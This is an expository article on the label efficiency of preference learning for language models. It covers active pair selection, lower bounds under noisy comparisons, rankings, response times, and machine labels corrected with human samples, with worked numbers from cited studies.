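Active selection can still save labels by avoiding comparisons that give little information. Comparing an answer with one that is 5 points worse gives about 1/38 as much information as comparing it with one that is equally good. A developer who replaced all such comparisons with near ties could therefore reach the same precision with about 1/38 as many labels, but halving the error would still take four times as many.

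Jamieson and Nowak also give an algorithm for raters who sometimes err. It still needs very few comparisons, on the order of d log² n, but it guarantees only an approximately correct ranking.

### How noisy are borderline cases?

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a lower bound that covers both the cheap growth of binary search and the expensive growth of the inverse-square rule. The task is to sort items into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable answers. Raters can label a single item directly, or compare two items and say which is more likely to be acceptable. For any method, there are cases in which the total number of labels and comparisons is at least on the order of

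(1/ε)^(2κ−2) × log(1/δ) + d × log(1/ε)

- ε is the share of items that the learned rule may classify differently from the best rule.
- δ is the probability that the method fails to achieve this.
- d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the rule is. For a rule based on a weighted sum of features, it is roughly the number of weights.
- κ describes how noisy the direct labels become near the border between the classes.

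At κ = 1, raters are correct clearly more than half the time, for instance 70%, even on borderline items. The first term shrinks to log(1/δ), so the total grows only with the logarithm of the precision, as in binary search. At κ = 2, raters' accuracy falls toward 50% as items approach the border, and the first term grows as 1/ε².

The table shows the formula's value when d is 100 and δ is 5%. The true minimum is these values times an unknown constant, so the table shows only how the requirement grows.

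| Permitted error ε | κ = 1 | κ = 1.5 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 233 | 260 | 530 |
| 1% | 464 | 760 | 30,400 |
| 0.1% | 694 | 3,690 | 3.0 million |

Human raters are probably closer to κ = 2. Suppose the chance of labelling an item correctly follows the Bradley–Terry curve, with the border in place of the second answer. Then, as items get closer to the border, a rater's advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to their distance from it. This gives κ = 2 if items are spread evenly around the border.

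Comparisons help by putting the items in order, so direct labels are needed only to find the cut-off. Comparisons can't find the cut-off because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change any comparison. Without comparisons, the minimum is on the order of d × (1/ε)^(2κ−2). For κ = 2, an error of 1% and d = 100, that is a million, compared with about 30,000 when comparisons are used.

Real raters may make too many mistakes to achieve that reduction, because the algorithm that comes close to the lower bound works only if very few comparisons are wrong. At an error of 1% and κ = 1, raters could place an unacceptable answer above an acceptable one in at most about one comparison in 10,000, and a higher κ makes the requirement stricter.

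### Stopping when the order is clear

Many active methods try to reduce the uncertainty about every pair's reward gap, even when the order of the pair is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, instead ask raters about the pairs whose order is still in doubt. A pair with an estimated gap of 3, give or take 2, needs no more labels because the better answer is clear. An estimate of 0.2, give or take 0.5, is more precise, but either answer could still be better.

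Their guarantee depends on the difficulty of the particular problem, which they say is a first for active preference learning. For each pair, they divide the variance of the estimated gap by the square of the true gap. This ratio is smaller for pairs with large gaps, which can be ordered correctly despite larger errors. The problem's difficulty is the largest ratio among the pairs when labels are divided to make that ratio as small as possible. The number of labels needed to order every pair correctly is proportional to this difficulty, apart from logarithmic factors and some terms that grow with the number of weights.

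They also prove a lower bound, which shows that no method can do much better on the main term if all the gaps are small. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the factor between the two bounds grows from about 19 when the largest gap is 5 to about 2,750 when it is 10.

Developers can save labels by no longer asking about a pair once its order is clear. Suppose they want the order of 100 unrelated pairs, of which 99 have a gap of 1 and one has a gap of 0.1. If they divide their labels evenly until the hardest pair is settled, they need 3,200 for each pair, or 320,000 in all. If they stop as each pair is settled, they need about 34 for each of the 99 easy pairs and 3,200 for the hard one, or about 6,600 in all. In general, with d pairs and a smallest gap of ε, Zhao and Jun's method reduces the number of labels required from the order of d/ε² to the order of d + 1/ε². The number needed for the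 near tie still grows with the inverse square of its gap, so if the gap were 0.01, that pair alone would take 320,000 labels.

In the example, half of the 6,600 labels go to the near tie. A developer who only wants a good policy could leave it unsettled, but Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should capture the relative quality of all answers, not just which one is best.

### An uncertain model or an undecided rater

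When a reward model predicts a 50% chance that raters prefer A, it may have learned that A and B are equally good, or it may know nothing about them. Another label is much more useful in the second situation. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use a measure of usefulness that separates the two:

information gain = entropy of the predicted choice − average entropy of the choice under each candidate reward model

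Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is, from 0 bits if it is certain to 1 bit if it is an even split. Suppose two candidate reward models fit the labels so far equally well. If both predict an even split on a pair, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0, because either answer would fit both equally well. If one predicts that 90% of raters prefer A and the other predicts 10%, the combined prediction is still an even split, but each candidate's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

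Calculating this for a large neural network is difficult because there are too many possible reward models to consider. A common shortcut is to train several models, called an ensemble, and ask about the pair on which their predictions differ most.

### Under 20,000 labels instead of 200,000

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used this shortcut in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They started with a language model of 9 billion parameters and had 200,000 varied prompts for training, including writing, coding and maths. They compared four algorithms, each of which collected labels in batches of 64:

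1. Offline RLHF. The starting policy writes all the answers. The researchers collect every label, fit a reward model and then train the policy against it.
2. Periodic RLHF. After every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, the researchers retrain the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the labels so far. The new policy writes the next answers.
3. Online RLHF. The reward model and the policy both change slightly after every batch. The current policy writes sixteen answers to each prompt, and the rater compares two of them picked at random.
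4. Information-directed exploration. This works like online RLHF, except that the algorithm picks the two answers whose comparison it expects to be most informative.

To pick the pair, the researchers attached an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model, which made it less than 5% larger. Each network is trained on the same labels but includes a fixed random component, so the networks' predictions can still differ where the labels give no guidance. For each of the 120 possible pairs of the 16 answers, every network predicts the probability that the rater will prefer one answer to the other. The algorithm picks the pair whose 100 probabilities have the highest variance.

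One prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", because a rater's choice between them would give the reward model information about how to classify the comment.

Under continual training, earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every training signal the policy received.

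With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000. Each policy's win rate was measured against the starting policy on 1,000 new prompts. At a minute per label, using fewer labels would cut the rating time from about 3,300 hours to about 330.

The tenfold saving over offline RLHF comes from continual training and choosing pairs together, so it overstates what choosing pairs alone would save. Asghari and colleagues conclude that each brings a large gain. The earlier work they review reported two- to fivefold gains, on a much narrower range of prompts.

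All the labels came from a simulated rater, a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. Its random errors followed the Bradley–Terry model, as the learning algorithms assumed. The same simulated rater also judged the win rates. The experiment therefore measures how fast a policy learns the preferences of a rater without fatigue or any biases beyond those in its scores.

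### From ten times to a thousand times

Asghari and colleagues also project that information-directed exploration with 1 million labels would match offline RLHF with 1 billion, a thousandfold saving. This figure is an extrapolation. For each algorithm, they fitted a curve of the form

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^−b

where n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants chosen to fit the results. The exponent b determines how fast the policy's share of losses falls as labels accumulate.

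The measured match and the projected one together determine how the two exponents compare. Between them, the labels for information-directed exploration rise from 20,000 to 1 million, a factor of 50, while those for offline RLHF rise from 200,000 to 1 billion, a factor of 5,000. Both increases have to reduce the share of losses equally, so 50 raised to the active exponent equals 5,000 raised to the offline exponent. The ratio of the exponents is therefore

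ln 5,000 / ln 50 = 8.52 / 3.91 ≈ 2.2

If offline RLHF needed 100 times as many labels to halve its share of losses, information-directed exploration would need only about 8 times as many. The saving in labels would therefore grow as developers demanded a better policy.

A higher exponent for the policy is compatible with the inverse-square rule for scores. When the policy keeps changing, raters see better and better answers, including many that the starting policy would almost never produce. Chen and colleagues' method, which compares new answers with those of an improving opponent, relies on the same effect.

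The projection is much less certain than the measurement. It requires offline RLHF to follow its fitted curve from 200,000 labels, one for each training prompt, to 5,000 times as many. The formula also assumes that both algorithms would eventually win every comparison. If information-directed exploration levelled off at a win rate of 95%, for example, the projected saving would stop growing there. Fitting a curve of a different shape, such as Aouad and colleagues' √log M, would also change the projection. The ratio of 2.2 depends on both the projection and rounded figures. It would be 2.0 if information-directed exploration had needed only 15,000 labels to match offline RLHF in the measurement.

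Even if the projection is right, a million labels at a minute each would take 16,700 hours.

### When active selection does worse than chance

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of choosing which two answers to compare. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 language models supplied answers. Each method picked two of the answers, and a large language model judged them. The researchers trained a policy on the resulting pairs and measured its average improvement on four tests of maths, instruction-following, truthfulness and general helpfulness. They also trained a separate reward model on the same pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

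| Choice of the two answers | Policy's improvement | Reward model's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| The pair with the most uncertain preference (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that are each likely to be the best (DTS) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| A strong answer and its strongest rival (MaxMinLCB) | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| A likely best and a likely worst answer (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
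| The pair with the largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The researchers treat differences of at least 0.008 for the policy and 0.02 for the reward model as significant. By that standard, the three established active methods (InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB) all trained worse policies than random choice did. For the reward model, InfoMax did about as well as random choice, and the other two did worse.

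The two methods that Melikidze and colleagues designed, DRTS and DeltaUCB, trained better policies with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random choice did with 60,000. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed 40,000 pairs to match the results of the full dataset without active selection.

DRTS and DeltaUCB select for large gaps, while the theory of noisy comparisons favours near ties. The training method probably accounts for much of this difference. Melikidze and colleagues trained the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the policy to favour the chosen answer in each pair over the rejected one. A pair of equally good answers gives the policy little to imitate or avoid, even if comparing them would help a reward model measure a gap. When the researchers used two other methods that train directly on pairs, random choice did much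 better than it had with DPO, but only with large datasets.

The contrast between the answers can matter more than the label. One method in the same experiment paired an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family, and treated the larger model's answer as better. It used no judgments and improved the policy by 0.137, more than any method in the table. But it improved the reward model by only 0.100, and its policy results were much worse with the other two training methods.

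InfoMax performed poorly even though it selects pairs in much the same way as Asghari and colleagues' algorithm. Asghari and colleagues use the uncertain pairs mainly to improve the reward model. Their policy also learns from pairs made up of the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest, which provide the strong contrasts missing from InfoMax's data. When they trained the policy without a reward model, the results were not competitive.

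An algorithm can also identify what is uncertain but choose comparisons that don't reduce that uncertainty. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three possible answers, one worth 1 and two worth 0. An existing algorithm encourages its policy to try answers whose rewards are uncertain. If the algorithm has not yet tried the good answer, its estimate of how the two bad answers compare with the good one is uncertain, so it favours the bad ones. It then draws both answers for the next comparison from this policy, so raters compare the two bad answers with each other, and how they compare with the good one remains uncertain.

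Li and Yan prove that, with at least 16% probability, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the best one for ½ × e^(r/τ) rounds, where r is the largest reward the algorithm considers possible and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. That is about 11,000 rounds if r/τ is 10, and 243 million if it is 20. If developers picked two different answers at random, two-thirds of comparisons would include the good one. Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the newest policy with one from the previous policy, which removes the exponential from the guarantee in their simplified setting.

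Developers have known since at least 2017 that active selection can backfire. That year, Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs of clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, and reported that this made performance worse in some tasks.

### Would people's labels give the same saving?

Zhao and Jun tested active selection on human labels from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, with the recorded choices hidden. They used each method to select 50 pairs at a time, then revealed the choices for those pairs and updated a linear reward model. Over 50 runs, their own method predicted the remaining human choices more accurately than random selection and four other active methods. They then used the reward models to pick the best of eight new answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and scored the picks with two other reward models. Their method's picks scored highest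 at every number of labels they tried, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

These results suggest that active selection can work despite human errors. But the raters had judged the dataset long before any algorithm chose the questions, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to a long series of difficult comparisons. Judges in education have used adaptive pairing, but the higher reliability of those sessions isn't good evidence that it saves effort, because adaptive pairing inflates the reliability statistic.

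Informative comparisons may take longer. *ResponseRank* uses response times as a rough sign of how strongly a rater prefers one answer, assuming that people decide faster when the difference is large. If so, near ties take longer than other pairs.

The answers may also be longer. In one example from Asghari and colleagues, about the reason for a 1933 order on gold, the least informative pair of answers contained about 60 words and the most informative about 250. The short answers were nearly identical, while the long ones gave different explanations that a careful rater would have to check against an article. The researchers chose this example because it was extreme, so the typical difference is probably smaller.

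The saving in rater time is the reduction in labels divided by the increase in time per label. If informative comparisons take twice as long, a tenfold reduction in labels cuts rater hours by a factor of five, and a twofold reduction saves no time.

Raters' shared biases could also do more harm when an algorithm chooses the comparisons. If all raters overrate longer answers by 0.1, they reverse the order only of pairs whose true gap is below 0.1. An algorithm that concentrates on near ties would collect many of its labels on those pairs.

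Active selection also requires raters to be available throughout training. With batches of 64, collecting 20,000 labels takes 313 rounds, and the algorithm can't choose the next questions until it has the answers to the last ones. Lambert describes contracts with one delivery of labels a week for six weeks. At that rate, 313 rounds would take six years. A developer could instead collect six batches of about 3,300 labels, but the reward model and the policy would then change only six times. Asghari and colleagues note that the benefit of retraining shrinks as the time between updates grows.

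## How much is saved by richer answers or machine labels?

Developers can save rater time by getting more information from each judgment or by having a machine make most of the judgments. Ranking nine answers at once can give about four times as much information per word read as comparing separate pairs. In one study, people supplied only 6% to 7% of the labels, and the results matched those of fully human labelling. But researchers have rarely measured how many minutes these methods save, and the inverse-square rule still applies to both.

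Precision in this section means high pair accuracy or a small error in an estimate. The estimate is a reward gap for richer answers and an average, such as a system's win rate, for machine labels.

### Ranking several answers

A ranking of nine answers, the most that Ouyang and colleagues asked for, produces 36 pairwise comparisons. Nine answers have 9! = 362,880 possible orders, so the ranking carries at most log₂(362,880), or 18.5 bits. Thirty-six separate comparisons could carry up to 36 bits. The ranking's limit is lower because a rater who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C.

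If the answers are close in quality, a ranking is worth still less. Suppose the rater picks the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on, with each pick following the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. For K nearly equal answers, the ranking has the same Fisher information as this many independent comparisons:

2 × (K − 1 − 1/2 − 1/3 − … − 1/K)

A ranking of four answers is therefore worth 3.8 comparisons, and a ranking of nine is worth 12.3.

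A ranking requires less reading than separate comparisons. At the average lengths in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a rater reads about 17,900 characters to rank nine replies to one conversation. Getting the same information from 12.3 separate comparisons would mean reading about 74,000. If reading takes most of the time, a ranking gives about four times as much information per minute. The real gain is probably smaller, because the rater has to remember nine replies and reread some of them. No study seems to have timed the same people doing both tasks.

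### Picking the best of several

Raters could also pick only the best of N answers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study what a reward model learns when developers pair the winner with one of the other answers. Increasing N has two opposite effects:

- It widens the learned gaps. With many possible answers, the learned gap between one that is better than 90% of answers and one that is better than 80% is about 0.12 when N is 2 and 1.8 when N is 16. Wider gaps make the order easier to learn.
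- It lowers connectivity, because nearly every pair includes an excellent answer. Raters seldom compare two mediocre answers, so the reward model learns less about their order.

In an experiment with a reward model as the simulated rater, 2,048 labels with N at 16 answers per prompt gave the same pair accuracy as 8,192 labels with N at 2. That is a fourfold saving in labels, but it would save human raters nothing if they had to read every answer, because they would read 32,768 answers instead of 16,384. They would have fewer prompts to read, but at the lengths in *HelpSteer3-Preference* they would still read 23% more text in total.

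Raters would also do more work if they found the winner through pairwise comparisons. A knockout tournament among 16 answers has four rounds and 15 comparisons, so finding 2,048 winners would take 30,720 comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues give an upper limit of log₂N comparisons per winner, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds. Choosing the best of 16 suits images better, since a person can look over 16 of them quickly.

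The advantage also disappears as the dataset grows. In a simulation with an artificial reward, N = 2 did at least as well as any larger N from 8,192 labels onwards. At 131,072 labels, it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

### Ratings instead of comparisons

Rating five answers separately takes five judgments, while comparing every pair takes ten. A rating on a seven-point scale can also carry up to 2.8 bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two answers. In practice, a rating carries less than 2.8 bits because raters don't use the scale evenly. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), about 80% of the answers received a rating above the midpoint.

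Ratings and direct choices also disagree. When Bansal and colleagues converted people's ratings into preferences, these differed from direct choices between the same answers for 58% of pairs. That figure includes pairs where one method gave a tie and the other a preference. Two people choosing evenly at random among "first", "second" and "equal" would disagree 67% of the time. Most of the disagreement probably comes from near ties, since raters saw the answers as closer in quality in pairs where the methods disagreed.

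Part of the conflict comes from rater noise. Four people judged each of 500 pairs, and the fourth agreed with the majority of the first three 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only the fourth person or only the majority called the pair equal. On 1,000 answers rated one at a time, the fourth person's rating differed from the average of the other three by 1.08 points.

To find out which kind of feedback trains a better system, the researchers collected both from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and trained a reward model on each. They used the reward models to pick the best of several answers. The result depended on how people judged the picks:

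| How people judged the final answers | Lead over the starting system, trained on comparisons | Lead over the starting system, trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Ratings | 4 points | 5 points |

So neither format was more precise by both measures. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 machine ratings and $600 for 46,500 machine comparisons, each made twice, once with the answers in each order. Ratings were cheaper, but these prices are little guide to human time. In the small survey of paintings described earlier, people took more than twice as long to rate as to compare. The precision gained per minute of human rating was not measured.

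### Asking what mattered

A choice between two options doesn't show which of their features the rater cared about. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), participants compared mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell. The researchers told participants how much each feature was worth, so that the researchers could check the answers. One group only chose the better mushroom. A second group also gave preferences on individual features, and a third group did both and described in words which features mattered.

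If a participant mentions only colour, the algorithm assumes that the other five features did not affect the choice. It swaps their values between the two mushrooms in every possible combination and keeps the same winner. One answer can then produce up to 32 training comparisons. These comparisons are only as reliable as the assumption, and a person may leave out a feature that did matter.

With the same number of questions, the third group's answers produced more accurate rewards than plain choices did. The advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered.

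Peng and colleagues also found that the second group took significantly longer than people who made plain choices, but the third group did not, even though it had more to do. They suggest that describing what matters feels more natural than judging every feature. But chance could also explain the result, because each group had only 12 people and the study could reliably detect only time differences of about one standard deviation or more. The paper reports significance tests but not times in minutes, so the gain per minute is unknown.

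The method is harder to apply to AI answers because a program can't easily swap the toxicity of two essays without changing anything else, the way it can swap the colours of two mushrooms. Explaining a choice can also take several times as long as making it, as it did in *PERSONAJUDGE*.

### Using response times

Recording response times takes no extra effort from raters, and people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and the person answers. The evidence moves towards the better option at a speed proportional to the reward gap, with random noise along the way. The model predicts the same choice probabilities as Bradley–Terry, as well as how long people take to choose.

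It follows that

reward gap ∝ average choice / average decision time

where choosing A counts as +1 and choosing B as −1. Suppose people prefer A to B and C to D almost every time. The choices barely show which preference is stronger, but if people decide between A and B twice as quickly, the gap there is about twice as large.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, derive the error of an estimate that uses both choices and times. For a single pair, their formulas give these numbers of judgments for a standard error of 0.1:

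| True gap | Choices alone | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 401 | 400 |
| 1 | 509 | 433 |
| 3 | 2,210 | 663 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 1,010 |
| 10 | 2.2 million | 2,000 |

Response times add a lot of information when the gap between two answers is large, but almost none when the answers are nearly tied. They therefore help a developer who needs to know how much better one answer is, but not one who only needs to know which is better. Whatever the size of the gap, halving the error still takes four times as many judgments.

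The formulas assume that reading time is known, so developers can subtract it and keep only the time spent deciding. Subtracting it is easier for pictures than for pairs of long answers, where differences in reading speed could hide a few seconds of hesitation.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) comes closest to measuring precision per minute. Its algorithms had a fixed amount of rater time, rather than a fixed number of labels, to find a person's favourite option. The raters were simulations fitted to individual participants in three datasets of real choices and response times. Given the same amount of time, the algorithm that used response times picked the wrong option less often than the one that used only choices. An algorithm that favoured comparisons between nearly tied options did worse than both, partly because those comparisons take longer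 to answer. The simulated raters followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, which real raters may not.

*ResponseRank* makes a weaker assumption. It uses only the order of response times within a group of similar judgments, such as those by the same rater. If a rater decided one pair in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3, the reward model learns to give the first pair the larger reward gap. With simulated times, the method matched an ordinary reward model using 61% to 83% as much data.

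The real response times in MultiPref did not help. They probably included extra work, since raters also stated how strong each preference was, judged several qualities and justified their choices. Using the stated strengths, "slight" or "clear", raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by only 0.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Agreement between raters was a better sign of preference strength. When *ResponseRank* gave larger gaps to pairs on which MultiPref's four raters agreed, accuracy rose by 3.0 points, and the method needed about 30% fewer pairs to match an ordinary reward model. This saves judgments for a developer who already collects four per pair. A developer who would otherwise collect one per pair would need four on each of 70% as many pairs, or 2.8 times as many judgments in total, although the majority label on each pair should also be more accurate.

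### The price of machine labels

Machine labels cost far less than any of these human judgments. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare nine answers to each prompt, at a cost of ¥0.32 per prompt. They put the cost of human labels at about ¥150 per prompt. At the ¥6.3 per pair they paid for three people's judgments, the 36 pairs among nine answers would cost ¥227. Both figures are more than 450 times the cost of the machine labels.

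The machine labels were also much worse. People checked 500 pairs in each main category and found that the machine was right for 78% of pairs on open questions, 56% on maths and 48% on multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy across all categories was 58.6%.

If those mistakes had been random, the machine labels would still have provided about 27 times as much information per yuan as human labels. At 58.6% accuracy, a machine label carries at most 0.02 bit, about a ninth of what a human label carries at 75% accuracy, but it cost less than ¥0.01, compared with ¥2.1 for one human judgment.

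However, GPT-3.5-Turbo erred systematically, favouring detailed, well-presented answers over correct ones. After training on its labels, the system won more comparisons judged by people, but the share of its answers that people found satisfactory fell by 4.58%. More labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo would have reinforced this bias.

Li and colleagues improved the labels by having the machine check each final answer against a known correct one before comparing the reasoning. Accuracy rose to 80% on maths and 82% on multiple-choice questions, while the cost rose only to ¥0.35 per prompt. Satisfaction ended 2.08% above its starting level. People may still have to write the correct answers, but one correct answer can help label all 36 pairs.

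GPT-3.5-Turbo is now several generations old, and current models make far fewer mistakes in maths, so figures from 2024 are a poor guide to the price and accuracy of machine labels today. The lesson about shared mistakes still applies wherever a machine's preferences differ systematically from people's.

### Sending only the hard cases to people

A developer can let a machine label the easy pairs and pay people for the rest. The difficulty is finding the hard pairs without labelling everything by hand. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do it in repeated rounds:

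1. A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.
3. They keep labels with strong agreement. Where the reward model strongly prefers the other answer, they reverse the label.
4. People label pairs from the doubtful part of the list, where the reward model has no clear preference or mildly disagrees with the label.
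5. The researchers repeat the human labels several times in the training data, so that the machine labels don't outweigh them, and train a new reward model.

To save more human labels, they ran this process on a random quarter of the data, then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset.

On HH-RLHF, pair accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the dataset. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. When people labelled the hard pairs instead of randomly chosen ones, the gain in accuracy per human label was 15.9 times as large on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as large on TL;DR.

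The researchers then trained policies on the resulting labels. The HH-RLHF policy won 58.1% of comparisons against the starting policy, compared with 55.7% for a policy trained entirely on human labels and 49.2% for one trained on GPT-4o's labels. Xu and colleagues think their policy did better than the fully human one because the process removed noisy labels. However, another language model judged these comparisons, and its preferences may have partly matched GPT-4o's.

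Each further point of accuracy took more human labels. In a separate experiment, people labelled another 1% of the dataset in each round:

| Human labels, as a share of the dataset | Accuracy on HH-RLHF | Accuracy on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| 1% | 79.9% | 78.1% |
| 2% | 82.7% | 80.7% |
| 3% | 84.7% | 82.5% |
| 4% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| 5% | 87.7% | 83.7% |

On TL;DR, human labeling of the first 1% of the data raised accuracy by 3.4 points, and the fifth 1% raised it by only 0.4. After the same five rounds without any human labels, accuracy on HH-RLHF was 75.7%, barely above where it began, because retraining the model on its own labels did not correct its mistakes.

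These accuracies are unusually high. For the reward models of Ouyang and colleagues, ordinary disagreement between raters made 90% accuracy impossible. The human labels in this experiment must have been much more predictable, so a project with noisier raters might have to keep more than 6% or 7%.

### Correcting the machine with a human sample

Sometimes a developer wants to know an average, such as how often people prefer a new system to an old one. A small human sample can then correct a large number of machine labels. Suppose people judge n randomly chosen pairs, and the machine judges those pairs and all the others. The corrected estimate is

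human average on the sample − b × (machine average on the sample − machine average on all pairs)

For example, people might prefer the new system on 60% of the sampled pairs, while the machine rates it better on 70% of those pairs but only 65% of all pairs. The sample therefore seems to contain slightly too many pairs on which the new system does better. If b is 0.8, the corrected estimate is 60 − 0.8 × (70 − 65), or 56%.

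The machine's bias cancels out because the formula uses only the difference between two machine averages. In the example, the machine overrates the new system by 10 points on the sample, but adding 10 points to both averages would not change the result. The estimate is still based on the human sample, and the machine labels only reduce the random error from which pairs happened to be in it.

To find the saving, let σ_H and σ_M be the standard deviations of the human and machine judgments, and ρ the correlation between them. With so many machine labels that their overall average has no sampling error, the variance of the corrected estimate is

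(σ_H² − 2bρσ_Hσ_M + b²σ_M²) / n

This is smallest when b = ρσ_H/σ_M, which gives

σ_H² × (1 − ρ²) / n

Without the machine, the variance is σ_H²/n. The same precision therefore takes only 1 − ρ² times as many human labels. If people and the machine each favour the two sides about equally often, ρ is twice their rate of agreement minus 1:

| Agreement between machine and people | Correlation ρ | Human labels still needed |
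|---|---|---|
| 59% | 0.17 | 97% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 75% |
| 78% | 0.56 | 69% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 36% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 19% |

Measuring a win rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 human labels alone, or 900 when combined with machine labels that correlate with them at ρ = 0.8. A standard error of half a point takes 10,000 human labels alone, or 3,600 with the machine labels. Machine labels reduce the number of human labels needed by 64% in both cases, but halving the error still takes four times as many human labels.

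Noise in human judgments limits how well machine labels can correlate with them. When two raters agree 72.6% of the time, as they did for Ouyang and colleagues, even a machine that knew the exact probability of every choice would have a correlation of only 0.67 with a single judgment. The developer would still need 55% as many human labels as without the machine. A developer who already knew the machine was perfect could skip the human labels, but they are needed to check that.

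The correction works only if the human sample is random. Xu and colleagues instead give people the hard pairs and mostly trust the machine on the easy ones, where they recommend checking less than 0.1% of the data, so they can use far fewer human labels than this formula allows. But if the machine makes a consistent mistake on pairs that look easy, human raters will rarely see it. Correcting the average also doesn't correct the errors on each kind of prompt. If a machine overrates long answers to coding questions and short answers to medical ones, each kind of question needs its own human sample.

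### Is human labour now a minor cost?

The case for machine labels rests on their price and on how few labels people still have to supply. Li and colleagues paid less than a four-hundredth of the human price for machine labels, and Xu and colleagues replaced 93% to 94% of the human labels. Machines may also agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo matched the majority of three people on 60.5% of pairs, about two percentage points less often than a fourth person did.

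The opposing view is that the judgments left for people are the hardest and most expensive. Xu and colleagues themselves argue that the pairs a machine finds difficult are often the most important for adapting a model to a specialised task. They add that when a company's data is private, its own experts may be the only people allowed to read it. More than half of the pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference* went to specialists, and the most useful human checks in Skywork-Reward-V2 were probably the slowest.

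A project can eliminate most of its human labels and still save little money. Suppose people label 6% of the pairs, but each of those takes five times as long as an average pair and needs an expert paid three times the usual hourly rate. The human labels then take 30% of the original hours and cost 90% of the original amount. With ordinary raters and pairs that take twice as long, they would cost only 12%. The 6% figure counts only labels, so researchers would have to time and price the hard pairs separately to learn which case is closer to the truth.
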